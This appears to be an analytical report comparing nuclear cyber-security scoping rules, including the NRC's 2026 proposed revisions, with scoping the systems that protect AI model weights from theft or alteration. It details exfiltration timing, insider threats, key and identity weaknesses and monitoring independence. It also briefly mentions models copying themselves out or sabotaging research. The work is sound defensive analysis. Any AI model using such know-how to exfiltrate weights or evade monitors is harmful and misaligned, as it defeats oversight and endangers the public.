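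Under 73.110, the licensee analyzes what the attacker could do. Shutting the steam valves cuts off the reactor's normal way of shedding heat, and opening them wide raises the reactor's power. Letting the turbine overspeed could break it apart and throw fragments across the site, so the licensee checks where they would go and whether a mechanical device would stop the turbine first.

Suppose the worst combination gives someone at the exclusion boundary a dose of 2 rem, even if the attacker also disables the digital system that trips the reactor. Then neither the turbine controls nor the trip system needs cyber controls.

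If the dose without a trip were 40 rem, the trip system would be critical. The licensee could add an analog trip, which might be enough, or show at the function level that no attacker can reach the digital trip. In the second case, the attack could not be completed, and the turbine controls would need only the plant's baseline program. The treatment of the turbine controls therefore depends largely on the design of a system in another building.

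If the same plant used 73.54, it would list the turbine controls, because shutting the steam valves cuts electrical output to zero well within 15 minutes. At 80 megawatts, the plant is far below the 1,500-megawatt threshold, so existing plant programs would probably protect the controls adequately, provided the controls are isolated and inside the protected area.

The 73.54 guidance also has an exception, but it does not exclude turbine controls. Under the definition that the NRC staff carry over from Regulatory Guide 5.71, compromising a support system has no adverse impact if it merely makes a safety system operate as intended and no sabotage results. A reactor trip after a turbine trip is a safety system operating as intended. But turbine controls come under 73.54 through the separate question about balance-of-plant equipment, where the relevant effect is the unplanned shutdown itself.

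| Device at the small plant | Under 73.110, with a worst-case dose of 2 rem | Under 73.54 |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine controls | No cyber controls | Listed, with existing plant programs as protection |
| Digital reactor trip | No cyber controls | Listed, with the full catalog |
| Badge-access workstation | Protected if the plant needs it to meet its physical security requirements | Listed, with the full catalog |
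| Emergency fax machine | No cyber controls | Not listed if the telephone is an independent substitute |

The savings on turbine controls are small, because 73.54 now requires little for a small plant's turbine hall. The large savings are on safety equipment such as the trip system, which always needs the full catalog under 73.54. To get them, the licensee has to redo its accident analysis assuming an attacker controls the computers, and the NRC has to agree with the result.

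The two rules share an outer boundary, the first connection with the off-site power system. The guide suggests that licensees consult the 2010 Bright-Line survey to find this boundary, but that advice does not suit plants that did not exist when the industry answered the survey.

### What the June 2026 proposal would change

In June 2026 the NRC proposed revising both cyber rules in *Modernizing Security Requirements*. The proposal carries out Executive Order 14300, which told the agency to reduce "unnecessary burdens" in its reactor security rules and make them "responsive to credible risks".

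| Provision | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 73.54(a), standard of protection | High assurance | Reasonable assurance |
| 73.54(a)(1), functions in scope | Safety, security, emergency preparedness and support systems | No change |
| 73.54(b)(3), place in the organization | The cyber program is part of the physical protection program | Deleted |
| 73.54(g), program reviews | Part of the physical security review | A separate review, as often as each element's importance to safety requires |
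| 73.77, reporting cyber events | Special notifications for events that harmed, or could have harmed, a protected function | Reports of attacks that harmed a safety or security function, under the general reporting rules |
| 73.110(a), who may use it | Part 53 licensees | Also Part 50 and 52 plants licensed to operate after the change takes effect |
| 73.110(b), what the licensee must protect | Systems associated with the functions in the two consequences | Adds support systems whose compromise would harm those functions |

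The proposal would also delete the opening paragraph of 73.54, which told plants in 2009 to submit their cyber security plans. Every operating plant has long since done so.

For existing plants, the most important line in the table is the one that shows no change. The NRC has rewritten all of 73.54 but kept the four-item scope list, including "associated with". It did not add the adverse-impact filter that it described when it denied the industry's petition in 2021.

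The physical security rule for the same plants would change much more. Guards and barriers would have to prevent any release above the dose limits, and would no longer have to protect specifically against core damage and spent fuel sabotage. The cybersecurity rule for existing plants would still use its 2009 list of functions, so the two programs would continue to have different targets, a difference NEI complained about in 2014. The NRC has asked for comments on how the new physical security objective would affect current licensees.

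The NRC says that no licensee has ever made a notification under 73.77, because plants have reported incidents through the ordinary safety and security channels instead. That is a fair reason to drop a redundant requirement, but the replacement covers only attacks that "adversely impacted" a function, so an attack that narrowly failed would no longer have to be reported under this section. The replacement also leaves out emergency preparedness, although the general reporting rules may cover some of those cases.

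A less visible change would lower the cost of keeping a long list of critical digital assets. People with access to the protected computers would need a criminal history update every five years instead of every three, or every ten if the licensee takes part in a government monitoring program. The proposed text keeps the psychological reassessment and does not mention credit checks.

The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026), released with the proposal, include DG-5103, which would revise the guide to 73.110, and DG-5085, which would be the second revision of Regulatory Guide 5.71. In the proposal, the agency says the new 5.71 would cut about 19 percent of the security controls, focus on safety and security over "general cybersecurity hygiene", and let licensees take credit for good practices they already follow.

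These changes affect the protection a device gets once it is on the list. Under the assumptions of the earlier 1,500-asset estimate, a 19 percent cut would save 1,425 hours on the 300 direct assets, far less than grading saved. A plant whose plan follows NEI 08-09 would not benefit from a shorter NRC catalog until it changed its plan.

### Arguments over the proposal

The general argument for the package is that the old rules are out of date. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes* quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". The NRC estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. That estimate also covers drug testing, guard training and spent fuel storage, so it helps little in judging the cyber changes.

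On cyber security specifically, the NRC argues that new reactors differ so much in the harm they could cause that applicants should be able to choose the rule that suits their design, whichever licensing route they take. This is persuasive, because otherwise the same small reactor could use 73.110 under Part 53 but have to follow 73.54 under Part 50, though the license would make no difference to an attacker. It is less clear why plants that already have licenses should be denied the option. One possible reason is that a large existing reactor would seldom pass the facility analysis, since it can exceed the dose limits if active cooling fails, and would do a lot of work to produce a list much like the one it already has.

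The more contentious parts of the package concern guards and barriers. The NRC proposes fewer tactical drills and exercises with mock attackers, citing the existing plants' record. It has asked whether new reactors, which have no such record, should get the same reduction. The answer has little bearing on which computers a plant should protect.

Critics have also attacked the wider program under the executive order. In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets license applicants reuse data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, opponents argued that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight, and the skeptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently. That dispute was not about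 cyber security, so it is not an objection to 73.110.

The same report's concern about the loss of experienced staff does carry over. At a congressional hearing in May, Commissioner Bradley Crowell said that the people the agency had lost were "the very senior, most experienced folks". A reviewer working under 73.54 can compare a plant's list with those of dozens of similar plants, but one working under 73.110 may have to decide whether a new kind of reactor would really keep doses below 25 rem if attackers controlled every computer. A mistake there could leave the plant's whole reactor side without cybersecurity controls, while a mistake under 73.54 usually leaves out a few devices.

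The NRC first asked for comments by July 27, then announced an extension on July 17 (*Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements*, 2026). The executive order called for final rules by November 2026. The agency has met that deadline for some rules, including the data rule and new procedures for licensing hearings. It published both on November 3, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. It does not appear to have issued a final security rule. Until it does, existing plants must provide high assurance under the 2009 text, and only Part 53 licensees can use the consequence test.

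## Scoping the systems around model weights at an AI lab

An AI developer has no equivalent of section 73.54 to interpret, so it sets its own scope. It can list every system connected with its models, or it can identify the harms first, as the NRC did for new reactors, and then look for the computers that could cause them. It mainly has to protect the file that holds the model weights. An attacker can do harm with a copy of that file, without damaging the original, so parts of the nuclear method have to change.

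### What a thief would get

A large AI model does arithmetic with billions of stored numbers, called weights. The developer starts with random values and adjusts them gradually during training until the model's output is good. Anyone who has the weights and knows how they fit together in the model can run it on their own machines.

RAND, a research organization, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the report that most later work on the subject starts from. RAND chose weights partly because so much of the money spent on an AI model goes into producing them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who stole the weights would avoid that expense and pay only to run the model, which cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

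RAND also thought weights were easier to defend than a model's architecture or training data. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and much of the training data comes from public sources. Weights take up terabytes, and most people who work with them never need to read the whole file.

The public has a further reason to care about weight theft. Developers use refusals and monitoring to stop people from, for example, making biological weapons with their models. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains that someone with stolen weights could run a model on outside machines without either safeguard. The developer could not take the model back. By 2024 RAND had already counted at least one case in which a leading model had leaked irreversibly.

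### How the documents draw the boundary

RAND limited its report to "the risk from theft, copying, or mimicry of the weights". It left out tampering with a model, knocking it offline, and stealing its design, training data or source code, though it acknowledged that all of these matter. It also left out models whose weights nobody considers critical to secure, including those the developer has already published.

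That scope specifies an asset and a harm but no computers. RAND identified the relevant computers by cataloging attack methods. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, the report cataloged 38 methods and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, with recommended protections for each. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the report's lead author, Sella Nevo, later proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

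The fullest attempt to turn SL5 into a specification is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a preliminary draft written for a nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from leading AI developers. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. It covers more than RAND did, adding AI research, the software behind it, and model inputs and outputs. It aims to keep everything it covers secret, unaltered and available.

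Their standard draws two boundaries, one inside the other. The inner one surrounds "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks for "systems requiring direct weight access", such as those for training a model, running it or studying its internals. The outer one is a hardened physical area that must contain any "system with network access to SL5-protected information". Its construction rules are adapted from those for rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. The inner boundary depends on whether a system needs direct access to the weights, and the outer one on whether it can reach protected information over a network, a test much like the nuclear question about attack pathways.

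Neither phrase covers every system that matters to the weights. A system that stores encryption keys does not need the weights to do its job, so the inner boundary, read literally, excludes it. Thiergart and colleagues cover keys through other requirements, including one that two people approve any sensitive operation on them. Key storage is a weight-adjacent system, meaning one that holds no weights but whose compromise could lead to their theft or alteration. Most of the difficulty in scoping an AI lab comes from such systems.

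Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises to maintain or improve the protections it introduced in May 2025, which it calls ASL-3. For models that could substitute for scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, it recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", one level below RAND's highest, but says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. The recommendations cover "stolen or modified model weights", so they include the tampering that RAND set aside.

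When Anthropic adopted this approach in February 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promises to make a good argument for its safety and also decides what counts as a good argument. Anthropic does publish a roadmap of security goals, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that the company says falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. This puts some pressure on Anthropic, though much less than an inspector would.

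### Which insiders count

The most disputed revision narrowed which insiders Anthropic had to protect its model weights against. Under ASL-3, Anthropic committed to being highly protected against most attackers who try to steal the weights, including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and its own employees. On May 14, 2025, about a week before it announced that the protections were in place, it amended a footnote. According to its change log, the footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new wording excluded all "sophisticated" insiders and all state-compromised ones.

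Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider as someone who has, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". The term depends on access rather than skill, so it includes a junior engineer with the right permissions and excludes a skilled hacker in the accounts department.

Anthropic called the revision minor, arguing that theft of the weights contributed little to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address, such as amateurs using a model to make weapons. Critics replied that organized criminals, who were still in scope, commonly get in by taking over an employee's account. A standard that does not have to stop an engineer from stealing the weights may not stop criminals who are using that engineer's account. The critics added that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exclusion covered.

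I think the critics were right about the captured account, and a list of systems shows why more clearly than a list of people does. An identity system cannot distinguish an engineer from someone using the engineer's credentials. A lab that counts the gang as a threat but not the engineer therefore still has to design that account's protections as if the engineer were the threat.

The phrase "systems that process model weights" has also been hard to interpret. It covers the training machines and the servers that run the model, but arguably not key storage or the system that checks passwords. One Anthropic employee, replying to Habryka on the forum LessWrong, said he had taken the footnote to refer to people with authorized access to the weights themselves, but was "not sure (even after asking around) why this is worded the way it is". Nuclear licensees had the same difficulty interpreting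 "associated with", which the NRC also read more narrowly than its literal meaning.

### Twelve systems at an invented lab

Suppose a lab has one model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and its weights take up 1 terabyte. The lab rents servers from a cloud company, keeps the weights encrypted in storage, and decrypts them in the memory of the machines that train or run the model. A researcher who wants direct access to the weights needs a colleague's approval.

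Following the nuclear procedure, the lab assembles a team that includes people who train models as well as security staff. The team names two functions to protect, keeping the weights secret and keeping them unaltered. If the lab added a third, keeping the model available, it would also have to list the power supply and the cooling. The team then writes down two consequences of concern. In one, somebody outside the lab's control obtains a usable copy of the weights. In the other, somebody alters the weights and the lab then uses the altered version.

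Under the association test, the team lists any system that has anything to do with either function. Under the consequence test, the team asks whether an attacker who controlled the system could cause either consequence or disable something the lab relies on to prevent it.

| System | Association test | Consequence test | Reason for the second verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight storage | Listed | Listed | An attacker could copy or overwrite the master copy |
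| Training cluster | Listed | Listed | It holds decrypted weights and constantly rewrites them |
| Inference servers, which run the model for users | Listed | Listed | They hold decrypted copies and answer outside requests |
| Key management | Listed | Listed | Its keys make the encrypted copy usable |
| Identity provider, which checks who is logging in | Listed | Listed | It can give anybody a researcher's access |
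| Build pipeline, which turns source code into running software | Listed | Listed | The servers trust whatever it produces |
| Hardware management controllers | Listed | Listed | They control servers from beneath the operating system |
| Monitoring | Listed | Alarms on weight access and outbound traffic | The lab relies on them to stop a copy in time |
| Internal AI agent platform | Listed | Depends on what the agents may do | Confined agents cannot reach the weights |
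| Research notebooks | Listed | Only those that can load weights | The others just send the model questions |
| Cloud supplier | Listed | Only systems and staff that can reach servers with weights | Its billing website cannot |
| Payroll | Not listed | Not listed, unless it can create accounts | It has no route to the weights |

The association test puts eleven of the twelve systems on the list, and an engineer could apply it in an afternoon, but the resulting list does not distinguish research notebooks from the key store. The consequence test keeps eight systems, though only part of the monitoring, and divides three more. To get the shorter list, the team has to know what each notebook can load and what each agent can do.

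The team should include weight storage on its list even if the weights are well encrypted and the keys are kept elsewhere. A thief who copies the storage can't use the weights without a key, but can keep the encrypted copy and wait for one. Protecting key management is more urgent, although it contains none of the model.

The identity provider raises the same problem of shared dependence as the emergency fax machine and the telephone. The lab requires two people to approve access to guard against one compromised account, but if the same identity provider authenticates both people, an attacker who controls it can supply both approvals. Anthropic requires a physical security key, a written justification and a second person's authorization for direct access to weights, and permission expires automatically. How much protection the second approval adds depends on whether it relies on something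 the first does not.

Hardware management controllers are the systems a team is most likely to leave off its list. They are small computers inside each server that let administrators restart it, reinstall its software and check its temperature remotely. A team that lists "the training cluster" as one item may never ask about them. A walkdown helps because the controllers often have their own network, and somebody has to account for the extra cable. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect the weights even when the server around them is compromised. Such chips would make the controllers matter less, but their draft notes that current commercial chips still fall short.

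Research notebooks are interactive pages where a researcher writes a few lines of code, runs them and sees the result. Most don't need the weights. In 2024 Anthropic planned to give researchers tools "without direct access to model weights", and Thiergart and colleagues go further by banning interactive coding inside a Weight Enclave, where all code must pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature before it runs. A lab that adopts either measure removes most of its notebooks from scope by changing the notebooks, much as a reactor designer can remove a computer from scope by installing a mechanical valve. The second measure would slow the work of researchers who study a model's internals.

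The agent platform, which runs AI models that write code and carry out experiments by themselves, is harder to scope. The SL5 draft puts their experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves, and an agent that can work only there should be left off the list. But agents also work on the protected side. Anthropic has used Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. An agent whose approval lets code into the build pipeline helps protect that pipeline, so the team should list it for the same reason a nuclear plant lists the badge-access workstation.

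An agent could also cause the harm without an outside attacker. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research as a kind of insider, though their first draft has no measures specific to that threat. The scoping question is what the agent could do with its permissions, whether a criminal or the model itself is directing it, so a team does not have to settle how likely a model is to misbehave.

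Monitoring also needs an independence check. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by people and by AI systems. If the same model reads the logs and runs the agents, a flaw in it could affect both. The ventilation controller with the false display had a similar weakness. A second model, or people reading a sample of the logs, would provide an independent check, like the wall thermometer in that example.

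Payroll is included as a control because nobody would associate it with model weights, and it is almost out of scope. At some companies, though, a new entry in the personnel records automatically creates an account in the identity provider. If payroll feeds those records, someone who controls payroll might be able to create an account for a fake employee. The account would probably have few permissions, and the lab can close the gap by having a person confirm each new account. Still, the association test would wrongly exclude payroll.

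### Reworking the timing test

The lab can borrow the plants' test for lighter controls, which requires that detecting a compromise and acting on it together take less than the time to harm. For theft, the time to harm is the time it takes to copy the weights, which depends on the size of the file and how fast data can leave. The lab controls that speed. Sending one terabyte takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and a little over nine days at 10 megabits per second.

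Suppose the lab's staff would notice an unusual outflow within 24 hours and could cut the connection within another 2. They need 26 hours.

| Limit on outbound data | Time to copy 1 TB | Result with a 26-hour response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | Fails |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | Fails |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | Passes, with about 8 days to spare |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | Passes |

The line between passing and failing is a connection speed of about 85 megabits per second. A notebook that can read the weights but not change them is the equivalent of a direct asset behind a 1-gigabit connection, and it needs the full set of controls. If the lab limits the connection to 10 megabits per second, the notebook could become an indirect asset without any change to the notebook itself.

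The limit has to come from equipment that the notebook cannot influence. That equipment and the alarm that monitors it then become direct assets, because the argument depends on them. Neither processes model weights, so a lab that counted only systems that process model weights would miss both.

Anthropic introduced limits on outbound data in 2025 and described them as preliminary. It expected to lower them over time until stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be "very difficult". The company also found that setting limits forced it to learn where its data was going, which is a large part of the work of building the list of systems to protect. Thiergart and colleagues want the limit enforced in hardware, so that it holds even if every other defense fails.

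By itself, a limit on the outbound data rate only delays theft. Making 1 terabyte take a year to leave would require a limit of about 0.25 megabits per second. Text is compact, so even that limit would allow some use. If each user reads 50 tokens a second and a token is about four characters, 10 megabits per second could serve roughly 6,000 people at once, and 0.25 megabits per second about 160. A research team could work within the lower limit, but both would be too low for a commercial service. RAND assumed that developers would need to keep their models online for customers, while the SL5 draft's main case is a lab using its best model internally, on a network with no outside connections.

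Several details can spoil the calculation:

- The file size should be that of the smallest version that would still be useful to a thief. If the lab also keeps a compressed version a quarter of the size, the nine days at 10 megabits become a little over two.
- Limits add up. A lab with the weights in ten server rooms, each limited to 10 megabits, has a combined limit of 100, and the test fails. This is the same error as assessing four ventilation controllers one at a time.
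- Detection has to count the total that has left. An alarm that looks only for sudden jumps in traffic might never sound during a slow copy, and then the time to detect has no limit.
- The test covers networks only. Under the SL5 draft, large transfers between sites have to travel on encrypted physical media, and what protects those is the encryption and the people handling them.

The test differs most from the nuclear version in what counts as a response. A plant operator who discovers the failed cooling late may still have time to save some of the equipment, but if the lab discovers the theft an hour after the copy is complete, it can find out who did it and fix the weakness while the thief still has the model. Detection after the copy is complete therefore doesn't count in the test. The clock also has to start when the copying starts, because the calculation covers only file transfers,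 not the attacker's earlier presence on the network.

An outbound limit doesn't stop someone from altering the weights, which might involve very little data. But the lab can keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved weights and have each server check it before loading them. The time to harm is then the time until a server uses the altered weights, and the check happens before that. If the lab finds an alteration late, it can restore a clean copy, but it may have to discard whatever the altered model produced, including code. The lab should therefore classify each system separately for theft and alteration, and use the more demanding class.

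### The boundary with the cloud company

A cloud company owns the lab's servers. Its technicians can open the racks, and its software starts the machines and manages their network. The lab can't inspect the company's data center in person whenever it likes, so it needs the company's help to complete its own list of systems.

Anthropic requires outside partners to have "equivalent security controls", including separation between systems, audit logs and protection against insiders. The public cannot see how those terms work in practice, which was part of the argument on LessWrong. Habryka contended that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and that a senior executive at Google, Amazon or Microsoft could give such a team physical access to the machines running Claude. He thought an attempt was unlikely but argued that the promise covered it.

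Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, replied that the company extended its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed its models, including cloud environments, and could not discuss particular partners. When Habryka asked whether this held even against a supplier's executives, Clinton referred him to the May 2025 footnote excluding sophisticated insiders. Under that reading, people at the supplier count as insiders. Habryka thought this stretched the word badly and estimated that it covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had assumed 50 to 100. The other Anthropic employee did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to weights. He also thought that people who could merely log in to the same machines would find it quite difficult to take the weights.

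Both sides may be right, since one is counting people who can reach the machines and the other is counting people with permission to use the weights. The consequence test applies to the first group. The typical attacker to consider is someone who can reach the machines without permission to use the weights, and the analysis has to show whether the weights are hard to take from that position.

No one has authority over both the lab and its cloud supplier to settle which of them must protect a given system. When the NRC and FERC disagreed over turbine buildings, both were federal agencies with public orders, and they could sign an agreement. A lab and its supplier have a private contract. The closest thing to FERC's default would be a contract term putting every supplier system that can reach decrypted weights on the lab's list until the supplier shows in writing which of its own controls cover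 it. The default should fall on the lab because the lab can refuse to put its weights on the supplier's systems. A small lab may not have the bargaining power to get this term, and the supplier may reasonably decline to describe its defenses to a customer that also buys from its rivals. An independent auditor who could see both companies' lists would help with the supplier's reluctance to disclose.

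It would also help if the two companies drew up their lists separately and then compared them. In the 2010 survey, every nuclear licensee gave the answer that left it with one regulator, and nobody had a second set of answers to check these against.

Thiergart and colleagues would decide much of this by location. Nobody without the highest internal clearance could enter a hardened area unescorted, whoever employed them, and two cleared people would have to be present at all times. A supplier's technician without that clearance would therefore need an escort. This approach also assumes that the lab's rules apply inside the supplier's building, which a company with thousands of other customers may be reluctant to accept. Chips that hide the weights from the server's owner would be better, but the draft notes that commercial chip makers do not design against physical attack.

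Some suppliers also build competing models. Anthropic suggests that developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". Unless such a regime exists, a lab has no good reason to exclude a competitor's executives from the threats it considers.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A nuclear plant has at most a few reactors, all in fixed locations, but a lab may have the same weights on thousands of servers. Each new copy brings the machines, keys and people around it into scope, so the list of what the lab must protect grows as the model becomes more popular. The lab can shorten the list by deleting copies, but a plant can't do the same with equipment it needs, such as cooling pumps.

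Plants also change slowly. Licensees evaluate every modification to a listed asset before making it, which is manageable when a control system lasts twenty years. An AI lab may change its training software several times a week, and a hand-built list would be out of date before the team finished checking it. The lab needs to identify critical systems by rule instead, for example by treating any machine that can obtain a decryption key as critical from the moment it exists. In 2024 Anthropic planned to have engineers define all new production infrastructure in files that the security team could review. A lab that does this can generate most of its list from the files. It still needs to look for systems the files omit, and in May 2025 Anthropic was still working on reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

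The criteria for calling a computer critical are also less stable at an AI lab than at a nuclear plant. Harm from a reactor leak is measured against a dose of 25 rem at the boundary, and the physics behind that measure does not change. Harm from stolen weights depends on what the model can do, which the developer judges for itself. In the SL5 draft, the organization designates its own "covered models". When a new model crosses the threshold, every system around it becomes critical, even if the systems themselves have not changed.

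NRC inspectors cited licensees for leaving devices off their lists, so the lists grew. An AI lab has an incentive to list fewer systems, because each listed system slows its researchers down and no regulator checks what it left out. Under the SL5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or a site security manager accredits its hardened areas, whereas a government facility would answer to an outside authority. Anthropic has hired outside auditors, who suggested improvements to its design, and aims to have independent reviewers examine its risk reports, but neither group can order it to put a system back on the list. A lab that wants an honest list therefore has to enforce that itself. The most useful rule to copy is the default in NEI 13-10, under which a device gets the full set of controls until somebody shows that it needs fewer.

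The idea of alternate means carries over worst. A plant can drop a fax machine from its list because the telephone delivers the same warning, but a backup cannot make stolen weights secret again. A second copy at another site lets a lab recover from a fire or an alteration, but it also gives a thief another place to try. The existence of a backup therefore doesn't justify exempting a storage system from protection against theft. For theft, the lab can count only a separate barrier that would still hold after that system failed, such as a key kept by people and machines that the compromised system cannot control.
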